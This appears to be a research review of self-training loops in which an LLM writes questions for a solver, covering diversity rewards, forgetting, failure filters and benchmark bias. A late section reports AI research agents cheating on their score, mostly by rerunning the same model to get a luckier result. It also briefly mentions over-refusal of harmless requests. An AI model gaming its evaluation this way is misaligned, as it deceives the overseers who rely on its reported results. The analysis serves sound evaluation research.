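The difficulty score is 1 − |self-consistency − 0.75| / 0.4 when self-consistency is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise. For a question with a self-consistency of 0.75, the reward is 6 in an empty cluster, about 2.8 in a cluster with an average count, and barely above 1 in a cluster with five times the average. If the solver's answers vary so much that self-consistency falls below 0.5, the question gets no reward, however unusual its topic.

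Prism also starts each round's questioner from the latest solver instead of the previous questioner, so that old habits don't carry over. It trains the solver as R-Zero does. Mishra ran both systems for four rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and counted where their questions fell:

| Questioner | Clusters in use | Questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89 of 128 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 of 128 | 79.5% |
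| Prism | 107 of 128 | 42.4% |

Training with R-Zero made the generated questions less varied than the untrained model's. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average cluster size, and almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. The solver averaged 49.9 over seven mathematics benchmarks with R-Zero and 52.5 with Prism, which scored 1.0 to 4.0 points higher on every benchmark.

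Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero with the same model, hardware and training budget. But five of the seven scores match, to two decimal places, the ones published a month earlier in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce them, so the conditions may not have been as equal as the paper describes.

The ablations use only MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

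| Questioner's reward | Starts from previous questioner | Starts from solver |
|---|---|---|
| Without rarity | 79.60% | 79.12% |
| With rarity | 80.46% | 81.02% |

The full gain is 1.42 points, or about seven problems, and it depends on the formula's rarity weight of 5. Accuracy was 78.32% with a weight of 1, 79.80% with 3 and 78.80% with 8. The weights of 1 and 8 did worse than R-Zero, so a weak rarity bonus did worse than none. Random variation between runs could easily produce this pattern. Prism does change which questions the model writes, and takes only 2.4 extra minutes in a 145-minute round, but the evidence that wider coverage improves the solver is weaker.

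### Remembering earlier rounds

R-Diverse addresses two weaknesses in R-Zero's repetition penalty, which ignores earlier rounds and compares only wording. The system stores each round's accepted questions and penalises a new question for resembling either its closest match in the store or the store as a whole. To compare methods rather than wording, R-Diverse has a coding model write a short Python program that solves each question, with neutral variable names and the numbers kept separate from the procedure. An embedding model then compares the programs. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should therefore count as similar to one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

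On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average mathematics score rose in every round and reached 52.6 in the fifth. R-Zero's peaked at 49.1 in the third round, then fell to 42.9. Removing the memory and everything that depends on it lowered R-Diverse's final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they ran R-Diverse and R-Zero as part of their tests of R-Quest. They ran both for five rounds with the same number of candidate questions. R-Diverse's best round beat R-Zero's best round by 0.7 points on the same model and by 0.4 on OctoThinker-3B. R-Diverse's own paper reported a lead of 3.5 points, also measured from R-Zero's best round.

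### What measures of variety miss

Measuring word overlap doesn't catch reworded exercises, as in R-Zero, and scores for variety of wording are easy to inflate. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, but the questions were becoming much longer at the same time, and longer texts tend to contain more distinct word pairs.

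Embeddings can capture more than wording, but which questions count as similar depends on the embedding model. Two questions in one Prism cluster may need different methods, and the clusters can't represent a topic that MATH lacks. Mishra also measured Prism's coverage with the same embedding model that set its rewards, so the questioner may partly have learned to write questions that differ by that model's measure.

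R-Diverse's programs can hide important differences between questions. In one pair that the paper treats as equivalent, the first question is how many ways there are to paint ten houses in three colours with no two neighbours the same colour. In the second, there are 20 houses and ten colours, and each house must get a "unique" colour, which is impossible if read literally. The coding model is instructed to guess the intended problem when a question is flawed, so a sound question and a faulty one can produce nearly the same program.

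A model acting as judge can reason about what a question requires, but its verdict depends on its instructions. The share of R-Zero's questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if both use the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. R-Quest's judge uses a narrower standard that requires both the setup and the task to match. GPT-4o also saw only the three stored questions that the embedding model ranked closest, so it couldn't catch duplicates that were ranked lower. The opposite trends in the two systems are therefore more informative than the percentages.

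Some repetition may be useful in any case, since R-Quest's solver did worse with a stricter novelty check.

### How the filter changes the mix of topics

Even when the questioner covers every topic, the filter changes the proportions. Suppose people ask a solver 1,000 mathematics questions in these proportions:

| Topic | Share in use | Solver's error rate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
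| Arithmetic | 50% | 2% | 10 | 9% |
| Algebra | 30% | 10% | 30 | 26% |
| Geometry | 15% | 30% | 45 | 39% |
| Probability | 5% | 60% | 30 | 26% |

Each topic's share of the failures is its share of the questions in use, multiplied by its error rate and divided by the overall error rate of 11.5%. Arithmetic makes up half of the questions in use but less than a tenth of the failures, while probability's share is five times as large among the failures as in use.

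Whether the change matters depends on whether the solver stays good at arithmetic without practice. It may not, because all topics share the same weights, so training on geometry can change how the solver does arithmetic. If the solver starts to get an arithmetic question wrong, GRPO can correct the mistake only if the question is still in the training set, and a failure filter has already removed it because the solver used to get it right.

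### Skills lost during training

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, measured this kind of loss in a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on questions that another model had failed in all four attempts. Accuracy on separate validation questions levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions the solver had once answered correctly and now got wrong kept rising. The solver eventually got about 190 wrong of the about 500 questions it had solved at some point.

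Some of those losses are due to chance, since a question with a pass rate of one half will often look solved at one check and lost at the next. Comparing the results with those of a second training method, ReMind, helps to separate chance from forgetting. ReMind puts some of the questions that the solver has mastered into a queue and tests the solver on them again. If every new attempt is right, the question leaves the queue. Otherwise, the solver trains on the question, which then goes to the back of the queue. With ReMind, the number of lost questions fell to about 155. In 1,275 reviews, the solver gave at least one wrong answer to 21% of the mastered questions.

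Review questions replace new ones, so the amount of training stays the same. These are the averages over eight benchmarks, which started at 57.88 before training:

| Share of training spent on review | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 60.25 |
| About 1% | 62.98 |
| About 2% | 64.06 |
| About 4% | 63.19 |
| About 10% | 62.83 |

A very small amount of review was enough, and more brought no further gain. Three repeat runs with 2% review all scored within 0.2 points of the original. When Qin and colleagues used the same 2% for random questions from earlier in training, the average was 62.92, so repeating randomly chosen earlier questions gave about 70% of the benefit.

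Forgetting can take longer to appear. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on MATH problems of different difficulty. They then measured how many test problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
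| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

After 512 steps, training on the hard problems had preserved the solver's range best, and training on the easy ones had generally narrowed it. But when the team extended the hard training to 2,048 steps, the solver's overall range shrank. It kept learning to solve problems that the original model never solved, but it lost more of those that the original could solve. Nguyen and colleagues had also removed from the hard set any problems that the model still couldn't solve after a first round of training, which a filter that simply kept every problem the model failed would have left in.

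Over-refusal in safety training looks like the same effect, with harmless requests as the neglected topic.

### How many solved questions to mix in

Most evidence on how to mix new and old data comes from outside questioner–solver loops. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) trained a model on generated material about chosen subjects, mixed with older data. Equal parts worked best, raising the average from 41.1% to 44.1% on the chosen subjects and from 57.5% to 58.2% on others. With nine parts new to one part old, the chosen subjects gained only 0.3 points and the others lost 0.2. That loss is tiny, and the new material hadn't been filtered to keep only what the model got wrong.

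*Logics-STEM* (2026) did use failures, fine-tuning a model on 34,000 examples generated in response to them, either alone or with 10,000 or 30,000 examples from the original training set. Training on the mix with 30,000 original examples brought gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning. But the total amount of data grew along with the share of original examples, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Kazoom and colleagues also found that their solver did worse without original examples, though they compared only training with some and training with none.

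The cleanest test of the proportion of hard examples supports the opposite advice. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) trained a translation model to use prescribed technical terms, and varied the share of hard examples from none to all while keeping the total fixed. Accuracy on the terms rose from 78.7% to 89.9%. Making a quarter of the examples hard gave 71% of that gain, and general translation quality didn't suffer even when every example was hard. But all the examples came from one narrow task, so the model had less to forget than a solver that must handle many topics.

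In mathematics, the results depend on what counts as hard. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compared GRPO training on different tenths of GSM8K and found that the hardest tenth beat the easiest by more than 30 points. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on problems of the second-highest difficulty when its training left out the two hardest levels. Training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. A solver probably gets the hardest GSM8K problems right some of the time, but a small model may fail the hardest competition problems on every attempt, in which case GRPO can't learn from them.

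A model can learn from those too through supervised fine-tuning, but *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the largest gains at intermediate difficulty, with the best level depending on the model. *LPDS* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on variations of school problems and found that the best mixture was 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy.

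The right kind of easier question can also help the solver learn harder ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a solver to find a path through a star-shaped network. When the networks had ten arms of ten points each, the solver never succeeded and so never learned. Adding networks with five arms of five points each to the training data made the larger ones learnable. Adding networks with only two arms, or with arms only two points long, didn't help, and the solver learned only the easy half of the data.

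None of these experiments varied the share of failures inside a running loop. R-Diverse comes closest, because 30% of its solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, and leaving them out lowered the mathematics average by 1.4 points. But the solver's answers to those questions had partly disagreed, so it had not mastered them. For protecting old skills, Qin and colleagues' 2% is the best-supported starting point. A much larger share of easier questions makes sense when the solver needs them to start learning the hard ones.

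### Anchoring the loop with human examples

Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, uses human examples to counter both narrowing and forgetting. It takes 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, which gives it about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. Each time the questioner writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples at random. The solver trains on both the generated questions and the human examples, using only those of medium difficulty and giving the human examples double weight.

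The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct, and SPICE is the loop that generates its questions from documents.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

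The variety and length of R-Few's questions stayed steady, while R-Zero's questions grew longer. The examples in R-Few's prompt may be the reason, but they don't necessarily explain its higher scores. R-Few's solver also trained on thousands of human questions with answers, unlike R-Zero's, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the prompt examples and this training separately. When they froze the questioner, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0.

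Mishra objects that human examples bias the questioner towards the topics people chose, so it may never discover others. Yu and colleagues answer that some prompts contain no examples, which leaves the questioner free to explore, and that the examples only guide it the rest of the time. If the examples seriously limited what the solver could learn, adding more should eventually hurt, but going from 1% to 5% added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. At 5%, both models beat R-Zero on all nine benchmarks.

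Other results partly support the objection. When Yu and colleagues took the human examples from a single subject, the solver generally improved most in that subject. They present this as a way to control the loop, but it also means the choice of examples steers what the solver learns. SPICE, whose documents cover a much wider range of material than a few thousand questions, did slightly better than R-Few with the smaller model, though not with the larger.

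Prism's reported lead of nearly nine points over R-Few on AMC, a set of school competition problems, is unreliable because the two scores come from different evaluations. Mishra copied R-Few's scores from Yu and colleagues, who had measured R-Zero at 48.2 on AMC, while Mishra lists R-Zero at 57.3. A fairer comparison uses each system's lead over the R-Zero scores in its own paper. On the five mathematics benchmarks that both papers use, Prism leads R-Zero by an average of 2.3 points and R-Few with 5% leads it by 2.7, so human anchors do not detectably lower scores on these benchmarks. But people also chose the benchmark questions, so a solver would get little credit for mastering a kind of problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

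## How can one tell whether such a curriculum works?

Retesting a solver on the questions it failed can show a large gain even when the solver hasn't improved. Suppose a solver has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. On a single attempt it fails about 300 of them, which become the failure pool. If it tries those 300 again with no training in between, it gets about 210 right, so its score on the pool rises from 0% to about 70%.

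Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When bad luck helps put a question in the pool, the next attempt usually goes better. The reverse happens with the other 700 questions. The solver got them all right the first time but fails about 210 of them on the retest, which looks like forgetting.

A score on the failure pool doesn't show whether training helped unless there is a control. The simplest control is to have the untrained solver retake the same questions. If the trained solver gets 80% of the pool right and the untrained one gets 70%, training added only 10 points. This control fails in loops such as LoopTool, where the solver always picks its most probable next word, because the untrained solver would repeat its mistakes and score zero. Even useless training would then seem to help, since it changes some answers where the solver's top choices were nearly tied. In that case,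 the control has to be a solver that trained for just as long on other data.

The effect can be large in real models. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which paid writers tried to fool ELECTRA, an early language model, with questions about short Wikipedia passages. ELECTRA necessarily scored zero on a test set of questions that had fooled it. A fresh copy trained on 14,600 other questions that had fooled ELECTRA got 26.4% of the test exactly right, but a fresh copy trained on 14,600 of the original, ordinary questions got 25.9%. On a looser measure that credits partly correct answers, the gap between the two copies was three points, still much smaller than the 26-point rise from zero.

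### A control for the filter itself

An untrained control shows whether training had an effect, but not whether selecting failed questions helped. To test that, researchers need two training runs that start from the same solver and use the same questioner, source of reference answers, number of questions and number of training steps. One run trains the solver on questions it failed, and the other on a random sample of everything the questioner wrote.

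The random sample will also contain some questions the solver gets wrong, about 10% if it gets 90% right. It will contain fewer faulty questions than the filtered set, because the filter concentrates them. The comparison therefore measures the net effect of the filter, including the harm from the extra faulty questions. To learn whether difficulty alone helps, the designers would have to repair or remove the faulty questions in both runs.

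The two runs also take different amounts of computing time. At a failure rate of 10%, collecting 1,000 failures takes 10,000 questions and at least 10,000 attempts, while a random sample of 1,000 questions needs no attempts. A second control could spend the same computing time on a larger random sample. If that run gives better results, the filter may be a poor use of computing time even if it picks better questions.

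The training loop uses the questions that the solver gets wrong both to train the solver and to guide the questioner. Replacing them with random questions for one use at a time would show which use matters more.

Several published comparisons come close to the matched design, but each departs from it somewhere:

| Comparison | How it differs from a test of the failure filter |
|---|---|
| ReverseGen with and without training on failures | Changes the questioner, not only the selection of questions |
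| LLM2LLM against AugGPT | Also changes how the questioner rewrites examples and how often the solver is retested |
| VQS with and without its difficulty filter | The filter drops questions the solver always fails as well as those it always solves |
| D²Evo with selected or random real problems | Selects medium difficulty, not failure |
| VQS's equal-budget test of easy, middle and hard templates | Sorts templates, which each produce a mix of solved and failed questions |
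| R-Quest's matched sets of original and repaired questions | Tests validity, with the selection held fixed |

Most other comparisons, such as R-Few against R-Zero, change several things at once.

### Experiments with human question writers

The closest match to the ideal control is an older experiment in which people wrote the questions. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to three groups. Writers in the first group earned a bonus for each question that BERT, an early Google model, got wrong, and those in the second earned one for each question that ELECTRA got wrong. The third group wrote questions without a model to test them on. All three groups worked from the same passages and wrote five questions about each. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

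For every passage on which someone had fooled BERT, the researchers counted the fooling questions. They then built three training sets, each with that number of questions about the passage. One set contained the fooling questions themselves. Another contained a random pick from all the questions that the BERT group had written about the passage, and the last a random pick from the group with no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The team trained three models on each set, repeated every run ten times, and tested the results on adversarial questions from earlier research and on 12 outside datasets. These are averages of the published scores, which count only exact answers:

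| Model trained | Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the BERT group | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | 12 outside sets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | 12 outside sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
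| ELECTRA | 12 outside sets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on the random questions gave higher scores than training on the fooling-only questions on all 12 outside datasets, with all three models. Results within the training domain were more mixed. On new questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 49.2% after training on the fooling-only questions, 48.0% after training on the random questions and 42.9% after training on questions written with no model. On ordinary questions about the same kind of passage, the order was reversed, with scores of 67.9%, 72.5% and 74.4% respectively.

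The filter probably does more harm than the experiment shows. The training passages had an average of 3.3 fooling questions out of five, so at least about two thirds of the random pick must have been fooling questions. Even replacing the remaining third or less with fooling questions lowered RoBERTa's score on the outside datasets by 4.6 points.

Mixing in older data, the usual remedy for a skewed training set, didn't solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets after training on 23,100 original questions. Adding the 11,300 fooling questions lowered the average to 42.2. Adding the random pick instead raised it to 47.0, and adding the questions written without a model raised it to 47.7.

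One likely reason is that other workers had checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some faulty ones remained, probably a disproportionate number of them in the fooling set. Another is that the filter changed the mix of topics. Of the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 50 began with "when" in the fooling set, compared with 103 in the random pick and 148 in the set written with no model. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

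The writers in that study faced a model that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) reports a 20-round experiment that tested whether a longer process would work better. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa that the team retrained after each round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round, and other workers checked the labels. Eight researchers wrote the final test without a model, and 979 of their sentences remained after a check for ambiguity.

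For the first four rounds, the sentences written with no model produced the most accurate solver. By the 20th round, the sentences written with the retrained model did. The solver trained on them was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the sentences written with no model. The retrained-model set was also the smallest, at 6,911 sentences against 7,684, although each sentence cost about twice as much. It also worked better for training a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with it and 83.1% with the sentences written with no model. But on two outside test sets, all the trained solvers scored about the same as the model they had started from.

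Wallace and colleagues trained on every verified sentence, including those that had failed to fool the model. Their result supports aiming questions at a solver's weaknesses over many rounds, but it doesn't support discarding the questions the solver gets right. That fits the earlier experiment, where all the writers' attempts to fool BERT were more useful together than the successes alone.

The older experiments used supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gets no training signal from questions the solver always gets right, so a random sample wastes more of the training and filtering can help more. The closest recent comparisons, in VQS and D²Evo, modestly favoured selection, but both systems also left out questions the solver always fails, so neither overturns the finding about training only on failures. R-Quest's repair experiment strengthens one explanation for that finding by showing directly that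 invalid questions can cancel most of the benefit of training. None of this recent work repeated the comparison between failures and a random sample from the same questioner.

### Why a test made of failures is unfair

Researchers also build tests from questions that models get wrong, because a test that current models pass easily can't measure further progress. Such a test is biased against the model whose errors were used to build it. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, the original BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored 73.3%, 73.5% and 74.2% on ordinary questions. On the questions that ELECTRA had got wrong, BERT scored 23.3%, RoBERTa 49.2% and ELECTRA zero.

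Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias across 18 models and four datasets. They used a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which takes one model's internal representation of each question and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It then removes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few more drop out.

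Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also depended heavily on which one did the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places when its own pretrained version was the filter, and none rose. The remaining questions were those on which human annotators had disagreed most, and stronger filters left even less agreement. Some of these questions may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, which is also a problem when training questions are selected because a model gets them wrong.

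Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a test built from one model's failures can also reward a model for making different mistakes instead of fewer. Suppose two models each fail 100 questions out of 1,000, with 40 of those failures shared. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 60%. A test made from the second model's failures reverses the scores. Bowman and Dahl add that such a test can lose all coverage of skills already mastered by the model used to select the questions. This is a serious gap for a training loop, because a solver may forget those skills.

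In a matched comparison, both solvers start from the model that chose the questions, so the bias affects them both. A test made of questions that model got wrong can then help to compare the two runs, provided that they also take a test of ordinary questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark, avoids some of these problems. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one model also failed.

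This left 315 families of related questions. In 251 of them, at least three out of four people had solved the original question. The team audited those 251 and removed 115, nearly half, mostly because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. A loop that relies on a quick check of whether people can answer the original question could therefore still keep many faulty questions.

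The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Using five models to select the questions makes the test less unfair to any one of them, and 16 of the 18 models in the main results were released after the selection. But all 18 came from the same three companies, so they may share some weaknesses with the models used to select the questions.

By November, the five best models were answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. This suggests that such a test can become outdated quickly, but part of the high score may reflect how the questions were chosen. If all five original models had a 97% pass rate on a question, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts. The selection rule would therefore admit many questions that the models nearly always answered correctly. Only retesting the original models can show how much of the high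 score is due to progress rather than luck in the selection.

Kelly and colleagues get more from the test by requiring repeated success. They collect six attempts at each question and calculate the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right. If c of the six are right:

chance that all four are right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, or one third, although the ordinary accuracy is 83%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 successes in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

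In the repeated attempts, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A training loop that writes variations on a failed question may therefore produce many that the solver can already answer. Testing the solver on both the failed questions and new variants would show whether it has learned a skill or only the answers to those questions.

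### How published gains become inflated

Even a fair test can give an inflated score if researchers choose which result to report, and many papers report the best of several rounds. If a solver's true score never changes over ten rounds, and each measurement has a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. That is as large as many of the gains papers attribute to a single component. DiagEvo avoids most of this bias by choosing its best round with 600 questions separate from the test.

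Comparing one run of each kind of training is also weak evidence of which works better, because training on failures can be much less stable than ordinary training. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT ten times on fooling questions, its score on ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when it trained on questions written with no model.

The size of the test matters as well. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a one-point difference between two solvers could easily be chance. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions, according to Bowman and Dahl. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors but takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect.

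Baseline scores copied from other papers introduce differences unrelated to the method, as with the conflicting XSTest scores for one untrained Qwen model and the conflicting gains for R-Zero. Rerunning the baseline with the same test program takes more work but removes most of this uncertainty.

Many of the mathematics results come from Qwen models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. J-Zero gained far less with a Llama model than with Qwen, so results from one family may not carry over to another. Larger solvers could also respond differently, because faulty questions may account for a greater share of their apparent failures.

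The last common problem is contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during its original training. GSM8K and MATH have been public for years. A matched control helps because both solvers start with the same exposure. But a questioner that has memorised a benchmark can write close copies of its questions, and the failure filter might keep more of those copies than random selection would. Searching the generated data for near-matches to the test reduces the risk, and using private test questions reduces it further. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private for this reason.

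### Held-out tests and a capability check that is too coarse

An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows both careful testing and some of its limits. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. The agents search for training methods and don't have to select questions that a solver gets wrong, so this isn't a failure-filtered loop. But they repeatedly improve their methods against a score, so the same measurement problems arise.

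For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. They knew nothing about a further benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to it. For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. In a separate experiment, methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise.

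For further tests, the researchers picked whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. Because the benchmark had then been used for selection, it was no longer an independent test. They therefore ran a final test, which had played no part in any selection, using conversations in which another model invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved the results on almost every behaviour. A question-writing loop needs the same separation, with one set of questions for choosing the round or settings and another for the final score.

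Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. They acknowledge that the best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If every method were equally good and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 points too high. Some agents exploited this noise. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, they ran the same model again in the hope of a higher score, and one of those runs reached the top three.

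To protect other skills, the study rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. It used 300 questions to test knowledge and 200 for each of the others. A drop counted as clear only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. At 80% accuracy on 200 questions, each interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so the score has to fall by about 11 points before the intervals separate.

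Large losses could therefore pass the check. One of the chosen methods lowered the mathematics score by 10 points, and the instruction-following score fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that skills are unchanged. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would detect a drop of about 8 points with the same 200 questions. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 3,000 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the two models question by question.

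### What to measure in each round

Designers need to notice trouble before benchmark scores fall, and these six measurements cover the main risks. A random sample of 200 questions is enough to detect large changes in validity or label accuracy, though each estimate may be off by six or seven percentage points.

| Measure | What to do in each round |
|---|---|
| Validity | Have people or a stronger model check a random sample from before the failure filter and another from after it |
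| Label accuracy | Compare the reference answers to valid questions with answers from an independent source |
| Pass rates | Make several new attempts at each sampled question with both the current solver and the untrained one |
| Variety | Count the kinds of question, using a different measure from the one that rewards the questioner |
| Held-out scores | Test the solver and its random-sample control on the same outside questions, and save a separate set for the final result |
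| Retained skills | Retest questions that the original solver reliably answered, and in safety training include harmless requests that look suspicious |
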